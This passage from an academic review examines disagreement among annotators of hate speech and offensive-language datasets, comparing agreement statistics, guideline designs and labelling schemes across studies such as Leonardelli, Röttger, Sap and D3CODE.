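Members of a group also disagree with one another. Martinez (2024), in *Analytic Racecraft*, asked 1,211 people in three studies to rate how racist anti-immigrant tweets were. For the first study, Martinez recruited roughly equal numbers of Black, Latino and white Americans, who rated the same tweets on a nine-point scale in three separate rounds (Dolan, 2025, *Is psychology getting race wrong?*). Martinez excluded people whose answers were too inconsistent, so carelessness can't explain much of the disagreement.

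White participants gave lower ratings on average, as the competence account would predict. But people disagreed about as much within each racial category as in the whole sample. Some rated one tweet as more racist than another while other people rated the same two the other way round, so they weren't just using the scale differently. Political ideology and beliefs about the causes of racial inequality explained part of the disagreement. A researcher who recruited only Latino annotators for these tweets would therefore still have to decide which of them to believe.

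Cercas Curry and colleagues could reply that Martinez asked for a degree of racism, and that people may answer by reporting how much a tweet bothers them. That is possible, but it shows a weakness in their account. They write that if identifying isms isn't subjective, individual differences between annotators must be symptoms of disagreement about how much the isms offend. Someone who thinks identifying isms may be subjective has no reason to accept that people who disagree about racism are really disagreeing about offence.

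It also fits poorly with the rest of their argument, which attributes disagreement to missing experience and to reluctance to name an ism. If they can use all three explanations, no amount of disagreement could count as evidence against their argument. The other side has a similar problem. Röttger and colleagues admit that researchers who collect personal views without specifying a right answer can't easily tell a real difference in belief from an error.

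### Agreement on the same tweets

If hatefulness is less subjective than offensiveness, annotators who judge both on the same texts should agree more about hate. An Italian dataset allows this comparison. For *Hate Speech Annotation*, Poletto, Stranisci and colleagues (2017) collected tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma by searching for neutral words such as "refugee" and "Koran". Four annotators worked in pairs and gave each tweet separate labels for hate speech, offensiveness, stereotypes and two other qualities. A tweet counted as hate speech only if it concerned one of the three groups and spread, incited, promoted or justified violence against that group. In *An Italian Twitter Corpus of Hate Speech against Immigrants*, Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues later widened this definition to include dehumanising the group and revised the guidelines. They also extended the dataset to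 6,009 tweets, of which crowd workers labelled 2,855.

| Label | First round, two annotators per tweet | All expert annotations | Crowd workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Offensiveness | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Stereotype | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The first two columns give Cohen's kappa and the third gives Krippendorff's alpha. In the first round, which covered 1,828 tweets, annotators agreed more about hate than about offensiveness. Hate speech made up 16% of the tweets and offensive tweets 10%. If the annotators used the labels about that often, then when one called a tweet hateful, the other did too about 61% of the time, compared with about 43% for offensive tweets.

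The difference disappears in the larger set of expert annotations. If that set includes the first-round labels unchanged, the annotators must have agreed less about hate than about offensiveness on the newer tweets. The team found these tweets by searching for words that had often appeared in hateful ones, such as "invasion", and this may have produced more borderline cases of hate. The revised guidelines may also have made offensiveness easier to judge, since Poletto and colleagues had blamed the original guidelines for not explaining its degrees.

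Crowd workers agreed slightly more about hate than about offensiveness, but the way Sanguinetti and colleagues selected them could explain this. They used test questions to remove unreliable workers and scored only the answers about hate speech. Someone with unusual views on hate was therefore more likely to be excluded than someone with unusual views on offensiveness. Five people also did more than 90% of the work, and some of their comments suggested that they hadn't read the definitions properly.

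"Offensive" also had an unusual meaning in this dataset. Annotators had to judge whether a tweet could hurt the group it was about, not whether they were offended themselves. The comparison is therefore between two fairly impersonal judgements, and is little evidence of whether hatefulness is less subjective than offence as Cercas Curry and colleagues understand it.

The results for stereotypes are more relevant to their argument. If shared stereotypes give hate a right answer, we would expect annotators to agree especially well about whether a tweet contains one. But they agreed less about stereotypes than about hate in all three columns. The annotators may have lacked the experience to recognise some stereotypes about Roma or Muslims, but they didn't have to rely only on their own experience. The guidelines listed the common stereotypes, such as that members of these groups are invaders,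 criminals or freeloaders.

The share of hate speech in the dataset also depends on the definition. Cercas Curry and colleagues propose that a stereotype is enough to make a statement hateful, but Sanguinetti and colleagues don't use that rule. In the first round, 29% of the tweets contained a stereotype and 16% were labelled hate speech. Since 81% of the hateful tweets contained a stereotype, about 16% of all tweets contained one but weren't labelled hate speech. Under the rule proposed by Cercas Curry and colleagues, these tweets would also be hateful. If the tweets already labelled hateful kept that label, the share of hate speech would rise from 16% to about 32%.

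Their rule would also exclude tweets such as "no more migrants in Italy", which Sanguinetti and colleagues label as hate speech without a stereotype.

### What would tell the views apart?

Comparing agreement on the two labels isn't enough to show which is less subjective, because agreement depends on how the researchers define each label and how common each one is. A better study would ask the same people three separate questions about each text: whether it expresses a belief about a group that is widespread in their country, whether it offends them, and whether it is hateful. Some annotators should belong to the group in question, and all annotators should answer twice, a few weeks apart.

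The definition of hate would have to be short. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines greatly increase agreement about hate, but this shows only that annotators can follow a standard, and they might follow a bad one just as consistently.

If Cercas Curry and colleagues are right, people who differ widely in how offended they are should mostly agree about what is hateful, at least if they have the relevant experience. Teaching a randomly chosen half of the annotators without that experience about the history of the stereotypes should bring their answers closer to those of the experienced group. If the perspectivists are right, well-informed members of the same group should continue to disagree about hate, even when they agree about the stereotype and find the text equally offensive.

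The researchers could distinguish ignorance from unwillingness by also asking annotators to predict which texts a panel of people from the targeted group would call hateful, and paying them for correct predictions. Annotators who can't predict this lack some of the knowledge that Cercas Curry and colleagues consider necessary. Those who predict it well but answer "not hateful" themselves know the panel's norm and either reject it or don't want to admit that it applies. More training wouldn't change their answers much.

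Each view may be right about a different question. People might largely agree that a text repeats a familiar stereotype but disagree about whether that is enough to make it hateful. Annotators could then answer the first question from shared cultural knowledge, but whoever writes the definition would have to decide the second.

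## What happens when guidelines tell annotators to set their own opinion aside?

Besides defining hate or offence, researchers have to tell annotators how to use the definition. They can ask annotators to report their own reactions, or to apply the definition regardless of how they feel. Some researchers ask for both at once, which makes the labels hard to interpret.

### Four questions about one message

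Suppose someone writes to a friend in hospital, "Get well soon, you daft old bastard." The table lists four questions researchers could ask about this message.

| Question | Plausible answer | What would make an answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it offend you? | No | The annotator misread the message or misreported the feeling |
| Would it offend other people? | Some of them | A survey of those people gives a different result |
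| Does it meet this definition? | Yes if all swearing counts, no if it has to be an insult | The text lacks something the definition requires, or has everything it requires |
| Did the author mean to offend? | No | The author had a different purpose |

Only "Does it offend you?" is about the annotator's own feelings. The other three questions require different kinds of knowledge. Predicting other people's reactions requires knowing the audience, and judging intent requires knowing something about the author, which a single tweet rarely reveals. A definition should be easier to apply because the annotator can compare it with the text, but many definitions mention the author's purpose, and applying those still requires judging intent.

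### An instruction that combines several questions

In Leonardelli and colleagues' study of disagreement, five American crowd workers labelled each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 presidential election or Black Lives Matter. The instructions began with the question "Would you find the content of the messages offensive?" Workers then had to judge the tweets only by their abusive content, "independently from your opinion" (or, for the election, from their political orientation).

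The guidelines then defined offensive language to include profanity and very rude, violent or vulgar language used "in order to insult or debase" a person or group. Sarcasm and jokes counted if the author meant to hurt someone. Offensive language could also be derogatory on the basis of race, religion, disability, gender and similar attributes. The only other label was "normal", so "offensive" was a merged label, and a worker who recognised a racist attack could not record it as anything more specific.

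"Would you find" asks for a personal reaction, but the next sentence tells workers to ignore part of that reaction. The definition then gives them a rule that depends on what the tweet's author intended. Together, these instructions could be read as "Would you find this offensive if you had no stake in the topic?" An annotator could try to answer this by swapping the target. One of the example tweets accuses Democrats of terrorising old people before the election, and a Democrat could ask whether the same tweet about Republicans would be offensive. This works less well for race or religion, because slurs and stereotypes about one group often have no equivalent for another.

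Leonardelli and colleagues say that their request for annotators to be impartial was inspired by the dialect experiment in the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which they take to show that pointing out annotators' possible biases helps to reduce them. But Sap and colleagues gave their annotators information about the tweets, such as their likely dialect, rather than just asking them to be impartial, and people may find it hard to set aside a bias they don't know they have. Leonardelli and colleagues also had no comparison group that labelled the tweets without the request, so nobody knows whether it changed any answers. A simple test would be to give the request to a random half of the workers and check whether Democrats and Republicans in that half agree more about tweets that insult Donald Trump than those in the other half.

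### Test tweets

Leonardelli and colleagues used test tweets to exclude careless workers. The test tweets were ones that three linguists had all labelled the same way. Workers labelled tweets in groups of five, one of which was a test tweet. If a worker got it wrong, the researchers discarded that worker's answers for the whole group. They then removed all answers from anyone who had scored below 70% on the test tweets. About 950 of the 11,700 selected tweets were dropped because they had fewer than five usable answers left.

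These checks can miss people who guess, since someone guessing on ten test tweets would still score 70% or more about one time in six. Like the checks in Ruddit, they can also exclude careful people whose standards differ from the researchers', such as someone who considers all swearing offensive. The researchers emailed some blocked workers, explained the problem and let them continue. This makes sense if the test tweets have correct answers, but it would be odd if the aim were to collect personal reactions.

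The instructions warned that the group would be automatically rejected if a worker gave a wrong answer on a test tweet. Workers who worried about their pay therefore had a reason to guess what the researchers would say, regardless of their own opinion. In fact, the researchers paid for completed work even when they discarded it.

### How far the workers agreed

The researchers deliberately included many difficult tweets. They had run five classifiers on about 400,000 tweets and chosen equal numbers on which the classifiers agreed fully, split four to one, and split three to two. Tweets that divided the classifiers made up two thirds of the selection but only 8% of the full collection. The researchers therefore also estimated how often workers would have agreed on the full collection.

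They then had workers label 1,173 tweets from OffensEval, a 2020 competition in detecting offensive language. The OffensEval guidelines count profanity as offensive, so the researchers added this rule to their own. The paper doesn't report the kappa values in the table, which are calculated from the published counts.

| | Main dataset | Estimate for the whole collection | OffensEval tweets, with profanity rule |
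| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five agree | 42% | 69% | 76% |
| Four to one | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| Three to two | 28% | 12% | 10% |
| Majority says "offensive" | 31% | 11% | 25% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Agreement in the main dataset is modest but far above chance. About 34% of all answers were "offensive". If workers had given that answer at random at that rate, all five would have agreed on only 13% of the tweets and split three to two on 51%. In practice, all five agreed on half of the tweets that the majority called inoffensive, but on only 26% of those that the majority called offensive.

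Leonardelli and colleagues compare the OffensEval tweets with the whole collection and find similar shares of agreement, which they take as a sign that disputed tweets may be naturally rare on Twitter. But the kappa values differ a lot, because nearly all the unanimous tweets in the whole collection are harmless. Among tweets that a majority labelled offensive, all five annotators agreed on an estimated 30% in the whole collection and 45% in OffensEval.

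The profanity rule may explain part of this. One tweet in the main dataset read roughly "I love this shit!", followed by a Black Lives Matter hashtag, and three of the five workers called it offensive. Under the written definition they were wrong, because the tweet insults nobody. They seem to have applied their own rule that swearing is offensive, which became the official rule in the OffensEval round. But the tweets also differed, since those in the main dataset were more political and OffensEval's organisers had searched for offensive content. To measure the effect of the rule, researchers would have to collect labels for the same tweets with and without it.

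The new OffensEval labels differed from the official ones on 75 tweets (6.4%), and workers had split three to two on half of those. Different people can therefore largely reproduce offensiveness labels if they use similar guidelines, at least on tweets that are mostly clear.

The share of disputed tweets in a test set also affects classifiers' scores. Across 81 entries in the competition, the average F1 was 0.92 on tweets with unanimous labels but 0.66 on those whose annotators split three to two. A test set with few disputed tweets will therefore produce high scores even if classifiers do poorly on the disputed ones.

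### Different views or mistakes?

Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects "genuine differences in the interpretation of the tweets" rather than poor work, and they want datasets to represent these different views. *SemEval-2023 task 11* (Leonardelli, 2023) calls training on a single combined label for subjective tasks an obvious misrepresentation of the data.

If guidelines tell annotators to ignore their politics and one of them doesn't, that annotator has made a mistake, and there is little reason to preserve the answer as a valuable perspective. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that personal opinions "biased" some annotators, which implies that there was a standard they should have followed. If everyone is trying to apply the same rule, a majority vote is a sensible way to reduce mistakes. It misrepresents the data only if the annotators were reporting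 their own views.

People can set their opinions aside and still read a tweet differently. One disputed tweet said that somebody should have thrown "this clowns bike off the bridge". Without the earlier conversation, a reader can't tell whether this is a threat or a joke. Judges who apply the same law also disagree, and courts publish the dissenting opinions. Leonardelli and colleagues could defend keeping all five answers in the same way. The split votes would then show where the rule or the text is unclear, but not that people have different values.

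The researchers also tested whether the close votes were just noise. They trained a classifier on 900 tweets on which workers had split three to two, once with the majority labels and once with random labels. F1 was 0.64 with the majority labels and 0.51 with the random ones, so the votes were not pure guesses. But the test doesn't show that both sides of a split vote are valid, because the majority labels would also do better than random ones if there were a correct answer and each worker was slightly better than chance at finding it, or if most workers shared the same prejudice.

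For *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a linguist read 2,574 of the disputed tweets and judged why workers had probably disagreed about each one. The main cause was subjectivity for 66% of the tweets, ambiguity such as sarcasm for 20%, missing information for 14% and carelessness for less than 1%. A second linguist classified 200 of the tweets, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.59.

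These figures probably overstate subjectivity. The linguist knew nothing about the workers and inferred personal bias when a tweet was about a divisive topic, as nearly all tweets about the election or Black Lives Matter are. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that this infers a fact about annotators from the text. Carelessness is also visible only when the right answer is obvious, so a worker who clicked at random on a difficult tweet would look like someone with a different opinion.

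Sandri and colleagues also count disagreement about swearing as subjective, and it was one of the most common kinds of disagreement. Their example is a tweet predicting that the second wave of Covid-19 would be "a bitch". People react differently to the word, but the definition required an intention to insult a person or group, and the tweet was about a virus. Workers who called it offensive hadn't followed the definition, and clearer guidelines might have prevented this.

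Asking annotators why they disagreed should give better evidence. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their labels alongside their colleagues', corrected their errors and sorted the remaining disagreements by cause. The categories included differences in perspective and disagreements that followed from an earlier one. Annotators often found the causes hard to separate. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes also having annotators label texts a second time, to help separate settled views from noise. But a consistent answer may still be a mistake, since someone who wrongly believes that all swearing counts will label it the same way every time.

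### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should decide in advance between descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views, and prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one view that the researchers have written into the guidelines.

| | Descriptive | Prescriptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A label records | What the annotator thinks | Whether the text fits the guidelines |
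| A disagreement means | Different views or a mistake | A mistake or a gap in the guidelines |
| The labels are useful for | Studying people's beliefs | Training a classifier to follow a policy |
| The main difficulty is | Finding enough representative annotators | Writing guidelines that cover almost every case |

Prescriptive guidelines, which tell annotators to set their own opinion aside, can become very long. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Even then, annotators will have to use their own judgement on texts that the guidelines don't foresee. Representing a population's views instead is also demanding, because researchers may need dozens or hundreds of annotators for each text, while most datasets have three to five.

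Röttger and colleagues rated eleven English datasets by these criteria. They consider the surveys by Kumar and colleagues and by Sap and colleagues very descriptive, and the Reddit dataset by Vidgen and colleagues very prescriptive. They rate OLID and Founta's dataset as moderately prescriptive. Davidson's dataset fits neither type, because its definition is short and relies partly on what the annotator thinks the author intended. A 2021 dataset by Cercas Curry and others is moderately descriptive, because its creators collected experts' views and left their disagreements unresolved.

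The ratings don't include the dataset by Leonardelli and colleagues, which would be hard to classify as descriptive or prescriptive. Its "Would you find" wording is descriptive, but its definition, test tweets and request for impartiality are prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues call such a mixture an undesirable middle ground, because the labels neither represent a population's views nor consistently follow one standard.

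Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, also advises researchers to commit to one type and publish their guidelines. He adds that if the guidelines are precise enough, it hardly matters who the annotators are. This is plausible for rules that anyone can check, such as whether a tweet contains a word from a list, but less so for a rule against demeaning stereotypes, because annotators still have to recognise the stereotype. Röttger and colleagues are more cautious, expecting some bias to remain under any guidelines and recommending a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work. The background of the person who writes the guidelines may also matter more than any annotator's.

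### Personal views, detailed guidelines and a short definition

Röttger and colleagues tested how much difference the instructions make. They randomly assigned 60 British crowd workers to three equal groups. Each group labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question and instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal view | Do you personally feel this is hateful? Ignore what others might think. | 73.9% | 0.20 |
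| Detailed guidelines | Does this meet the criteria in the guidelines? Ignore your own feelings. | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | Does this meet the criteria? Hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators in the personal-view group agreed 73.9% of the time, but judging by the kappa, they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. Detailed guidelines raised agreement a lot. The short definition didn't raise it at all, and the people who received it tended to disagree about the same tweets as those who gave their personal views. Röttger and colleagues infer that people who get little guidance fall back on their own opinions, even when asked to apply criteria. This is a problem for the many datasets whose guidelines contain little more than a short definition.

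The low values aren't typical of all tweets, though. To provoke disagreement, the researchers chose only tweets on which Davidson's annotators had split two to one. Half of these had a majority for "hateful".

The experiment also can't show whether asking people to ignore their feelings helps. Only the group with detailed guidelines received that request, so its effect is mixed up with that of the guidelines. A fourth group with the same guidelines but without the request would have separated the two. Most of the combined effect probably came from the guidelines, because a request for objectivity doesn't tell anyone whether, for example, a slur in a song lyric counts.

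The experiment concerned hate, and offence might be harder to define. A definition of hate can require a protected group, which annotators can look for in the text, while rudeness is a matter of degree. But researchers could write detailed guidelines for offence too, with rules for which words count and how to label jokes, quotations and swearing without a target. The kappa of 0.68 on the OffensEval tweets suggests that a few such rules might help a lot, although those tweets were easier to label than the ones Röttger and colleagues picked.

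### Does a definition help people agree about offence?

In *D3CODE*, a much larger study of offensiveness, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight world regions. Each person rated 35 English-language comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive" as profanity or very rude language that uses fighting or hurtful words to insult a person or group. This definition is close to that of Leonardelli and colleagues, but without the list of attributes such as race. The other half had to rely on their own idea of offensiveness.

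Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) report the results in a companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They measured regional differences with an F statistic, which is close to 1 if the regions differ only by chance. F was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. They conclude that the definition reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

The drop of 3.7 in F between the two halves could easily be chance, since under standard assumptions F values of this size vary by about 3 in either direction from one sample to another. The definition was also a weak intervention. It explained only the top of the scale, so people still had to decide for themselves what separated a 2 from a 3, and nobody asked them to set their opinions aside.

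Regions explained only 0.7% of the variation in ratings and countries 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. For annotation, it matters more whether the definition made individuals agree, which a comparison of regions can't show. In D3CODE, agreement within each region was very low, between 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement, even though half the participants had the definition. This is partly because the researchers chose many of the comments that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

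Annotators from different regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation than about other comments. This is a problem for a merged label, because a definition of "offensive" that includes attacks on groups covers some of the texts on which a short definition is least likely to produce agreement.

Davani and colleagues did treat some answers as wrong. They also had each person rate five comments they considered undeniably inoffensive, such as a polite request to explain a point in more detail, and excluded anyone who rated one as offensive. This is a reasonable way to detect inattention, but it assumes that some questions about offensiveness have clear answers.

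### "Offensive to you" and "offensive to anyone"

Sap and colleagues directly compared personal and impersonal questions. They asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. A computer model estimated both dialect and race. Five people in each group labelled each tweet. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

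| Information | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

People can evidently distinguish their own reaction from other people's. In every group, they were much more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them. A dataset's share of offensive tweets can therefore change by half or more depending on which question researchers ask.

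Kappa was also higher on the impersonal question, at 0.48 against 0.30 for the personal one, but raw agreement was almost the same, at 76% and 74%. The kappa values differ mainly because most people answered "no" to the personal question, which makes chance agreement more likely. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people judge offensiveness to others more consistently than they report their own feelings.

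Information about the author reduced the number of "yes" answers to both questions, although for the personal question only the effect of race was statistically significant. So people's own reactions depend partly on what they believe about the speaker, as Liu's theory of offence would predict. The drop is more surprising for the question of whether a tweet "could be offensive to anyone", because someone who doesn't know the dialect could still take offence, however harmless the author is. If annotators had taken that question literally, the author's race should have made little difference. Many of them were probably judging whether offence would be justified, which is closer to the reasonable-person tests that courts use.

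The instructions may have caused part of the effect. Both groups that received extra information also read that certain words, including the "-a" spelling of the n-word, are considered harmless in African American English or when Black people use them. The researchers had therefore told these workers how to judge some of the tweets. Some workers may have learned about the dialect, while others may just have followed the hint or, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, tried not to seem prejudiced. This may not matter much to someone building a dataset, because the added facts seem to reduce the dialect bias that classifiers would otherwise learn, without requiring annotators to suppress their feelings.

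### What higher agreement proves

High agreement shows that annotators are following the same rule, but the rule may still be wrong. Suppose one team's guidelines count every use of a slur as hateful, while another's count slurs only when they attack someone. If both sets of guidelines are detailed enough, each team might reach a kappa of 0.78. The teams would still give opposite labels to a message in which friends use a reclaimed slur with each other, and the kappa values wouldn't show which label is better.

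Annotators may also not be following the rule the researchers had in mind. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Americans label 3,000 of Davidson's tweets using the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, but varied the layout of the task. Some people saw both labels on one screen, while others answered separate questions in different orders. Annotators labelled 52% to 59% of the tweets offensive and 27% to 34% hateful, depending on the layout. If the definitions alone determined the answers, changing the layout shouldn't have affected them.

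Language models are an extreme example of how labels can be consistent without being correct. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same tweets under twelve versions of the task, three times each. When a model repeated the same version, its answers had a median kappa of 0.91, much higher than most human annotators achieve. When the version changed, the median fell to 0.76, and agreement with the human majority was only 0.54. Although the definitions stayed the same, GPT-5.4 labelled 19% of the tweets as hate speech on average and GPT-4o-mini labelled 40%, so at least one of them was wrong about how much hate the tweets contained.

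Low agreement is still a warning, because if annotators who are supposed to apply one rule reach a kappa of only 0.15, some of the labels must be wrong by that rule. But researchers who treat agreement as the goal may end up with a worse rule. The easiest way to make annotators agree about offence is to give them a list of forbidden words, which would label friendly swearing offensive and miss polite contempt. A rule that requires them to consider who is speaking and whether anyone is being attacked is harder to apply, so it may lower the kappa even while it makes the labels fairer.

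## How can a dataset record hate and offence separately?

Annotators can record only the distinctions that a dataset's labels allow, however good the guidelines are. Two more invented posts both repeat the stereotype that Ruritanians are dishonest, but only one contains swearing. The polite post reads, "Ruritanians are charming company, but I wouldn't let one do the accounts." The crude post reads, "Never let a bloody Ruritanian near the accounts. Thieving bastards." The table shows how annotators would probably label them under five schemes.

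| Scheme | Polite post | Crude post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of three classes | Hateful | Hateful |
| Offensive or not, then the type of hate | Not offensive | Offensive, xenophobic |
| Separate questions about hate and vulgarity | Hateful, not vulgar | Hateful, vulgar |
| Target and explicitness | Aimed at a group, implicit | Aimed at a group, explicit |
| Separate criteria for hate | Nationality, stereotype, may encourage discrimination | The same, plus an insult to the group |

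### Exclusive classes and separate questions

In *AfriHate*, annotators give each tweet one label: hateful, abusive or neutral. They record the targeted attribute, such as ethnicity or religion, only for hateful tweets, because abusive ones are often generic or aimed at an individual. The 15 datasets contain about 90,000 tweets, of which 16,666 are labelled hateful. The scheme requires only one main decision per tweet, but the labels don't show which hateful tweets are politely worded, so anyone studying polite hate has to reread the hateful class.

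A nested scheme like OLID's can miss hateful posts that are politely worded. *HateBR* (2021), which contains 7,000 comments from Brazilian Instagram, also uses a nested scheme. Only the 3,500 offensive comments can receive a hate category, such as sexism or xenophobia, so half the comments don't need the second decision.

Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labelling hate and offence separately, which few datasets do. One exception is the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Its annotators mark attacks on human dignity and calls for violence, and separately mark vulgar or offensive language. In *Multi-label Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection in Indonesian Twitter*, Ibrohim and Budi (2019) also use labels that can overlap. They want detectors to identify the target, category and level of hate speech too, so that the authorities can decide which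 cases to deal with first.

Asking about hate and offence separately takes more work, and the agreement figures can look discouraging even when annotators usually give the same answer. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* lists a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 for attacks on human dignity in the Gab Hate Corpus and 0.30 for vulgar or offensive language. It also lists a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, with values of 0.67 and 0.79, which imply that annotators' answers matched about 84% and 90% of the time. Fleiss' kappa is much lower mainly because both labels are uncommon.

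Two questions still aren't enough if "offensive" can mean either vulgar or upsetting. A Ruritanian bookkeeper might be more upset by the polite post than the crude one, because a stranger is more likely to believe the polite one. To record this, annotators would need to answer a third question about whether the post offends them.

### Target and explicitness

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Understanding Abuse* that abuse be classified without labelling it hateful or offensive. Annotators would decide whether the abuse is directed at a specific person or entity or at a general group, and whether it is explicit or implicit. Explicit abuse has a clear potential to be abusive, for example because it contains a slur. Implicit abuse depends on sarcasm, ambiguity or coded words. Some internet users, for instance, wrote "Google" and "skypes" in place of slurs for Black and Jewish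 people.

This scheme separates polite posts from crude ones, so researchers can identify the polite ones as hard to detect. But it doesn't always separate hate from offence. Waseem and colleagues' examples of explicit, directed abuse include both an insult about someone's looks and a tweet full of ethnic slurs. Annotators would therefore also need to record whether the writer attacks the person as a member of a group.

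Waseem and colleagues expect directed abuse to be easier to label, because annotators can identify a victim. As evidence, they cite 93% agreement in a study of cyberbullying, against kappas of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. But a percentage can't be compared directly with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If 10% of the posts were bullying, annotators guessing at that rate would agree 82% of the time, and 93% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.61.

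### How much offensive text is abusive?

Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, applied similar distinctions to OLID, whose definition of offensive text includes any profanity. They defined abusive language as hurtful language that a speaker uses to insult or offend others for their qualities, appearance, status, opinions or actions. The table shows how they relabelled the 4,400 offensive tweets in OLID's training data.

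| New label | OLID recorded a target | OLID recorded no target | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicitly abusive | 1,887 | 136 | 2,023 |
| Implicitly abusive | 668 | 58 | 726 |
| Not abusive | 1,321 | 330 | 1,651 |

They judged 1,651 of the offensive tweets in the training data (38%) not abusive, along with 62 of the 240 in the test data (26%). OLID's annotators had recorded a target for 80% of the 1,651, so most were not just untargeted swearing.

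Some of the 38% may still be harmful, because the new guidelines required annotators to choose "not abusive" if they couldn't interpret a tweet without its context. One example was "I miss you bitch!!", which could be affectionate or threatening. This rule protects friends who swear at each other and speakers of dialects that outsiders misread, but it also leaves some real threats labelled "not abusive". The relabelling seems to have covered only tweets already labelled offensive, because none of OLID's 8,840 inoffensive training tweets was labelled abusive. If OLID's annotators had labelled the polite post about Ruritanians inoffensive, the relabelling would have missed it.

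The guidelines are a decision tree with questions such as whether the abuse appears only inside a quotation. Three of the researchers tested it on 100 tweets and reached a kappa of 0.61. After discussing their disagreements, they relabelled the same tweets and reached 0.86. The second figure shows that they could settle their differences, but not that new annotators with the same guidelines would agree as well.

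Caselli and colleagues also tested whether the new labels help detect hate. They trained BERT on the original offensive labels and on the new abusive ones, then tested it on a separate dataset of hate speech against women and immigrants.

| Training labels | Precision on hate | Recall on hate | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Abusive | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

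They take the higher macro-F1 as a clear sign that the new labels capture abuse, including hate speech, that the original labels miss. The other columns suggest that macro-F1 rose because BERT raised fewer false alarms. After training on the new labels, BERT found less of the hate, and its F1 on hate alone, calculated from these averages, fell from about 0.56 to 0.52. Fewer false alarms help people whose harmless posts would otherwise be removed, but "abusive" is still not a substitute for a hate label.

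### Building a definition from separate criteria

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, break the definition of hate speech into five choices, which researchers make according to the purpose of the dataset:

- **Target groups.** Belgian law, for example, protects people from hate speech based on their language, but Dutch law doesn't.
- **Social position.** Researchers can include attacks on dominant groups, exclude them, or include only the worst, such as calls for violence.
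- **The speaker.** They may exempt people who reclaim a slur for their own group, or judge powerful people more strictly.
- **The reference to the group.** The text must contain a stereotype, a slur or a group characteristic.
- **Possible consequences.** Incitement to hatred or violence normally counts, while discrimination and general insults are optional.

Only the reference to the group is required. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but it isn't hate speech on this account, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority. Adding an ethnic slur would make it hate speech, because the slur connects the threat to the group.

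The polite post about Ruritanians contains a stereotype and might lead an employer to reject a Ruritanian applicant. It would count as hate speech for a platform whose definition includes encouragement to discriminate, but probably not for a prosecutor who must prove incitement to hatred or violence.

Khurana and colleagues intend the criteria for writing definitions, but researchers could also turn each one into a question for annotators and publish the answers. The platform and the prosecutor could then apply different rules to the same dataset without relabelling it. Each text would need up to five judgements, which would be expensive, and some judgements are hard to make from the text alone. For example, Khurana and colleagues point out that a remark that female comedians aren't funny may do little harm coming from an ordinary user, but could damage careers if an influential critic makes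 it. None of the 20 dataset definitions they compared takes the speaker into account. Offence would still need its own question, since none of the criteria covers how readers react.

### Predicting each annotator's answer

If offence is partly individual, a single gold label discards much of what annotators report. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) instead trained a classifier to predict each annotator's answer. A shared BERT model converts a text into numbers, and a separate final layer for each annotator turns those numbers into a yes or no. The shared model learns from everyone's labels, while each final layer learns only from its own annotator's labels.

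They tested this on the hate labels in the Gab Hate Corpus, where 18 annotators had labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. The table compares a classifier trained on the majority label, the shared model, and 18 separate classifiers. For the last two, they took a majority vote of the 18 predictions.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 20.5 minutes |
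| Shared model with 18 final layers | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 22.3 minutes |
| 18 separate classifiers | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 158.4 minutes |

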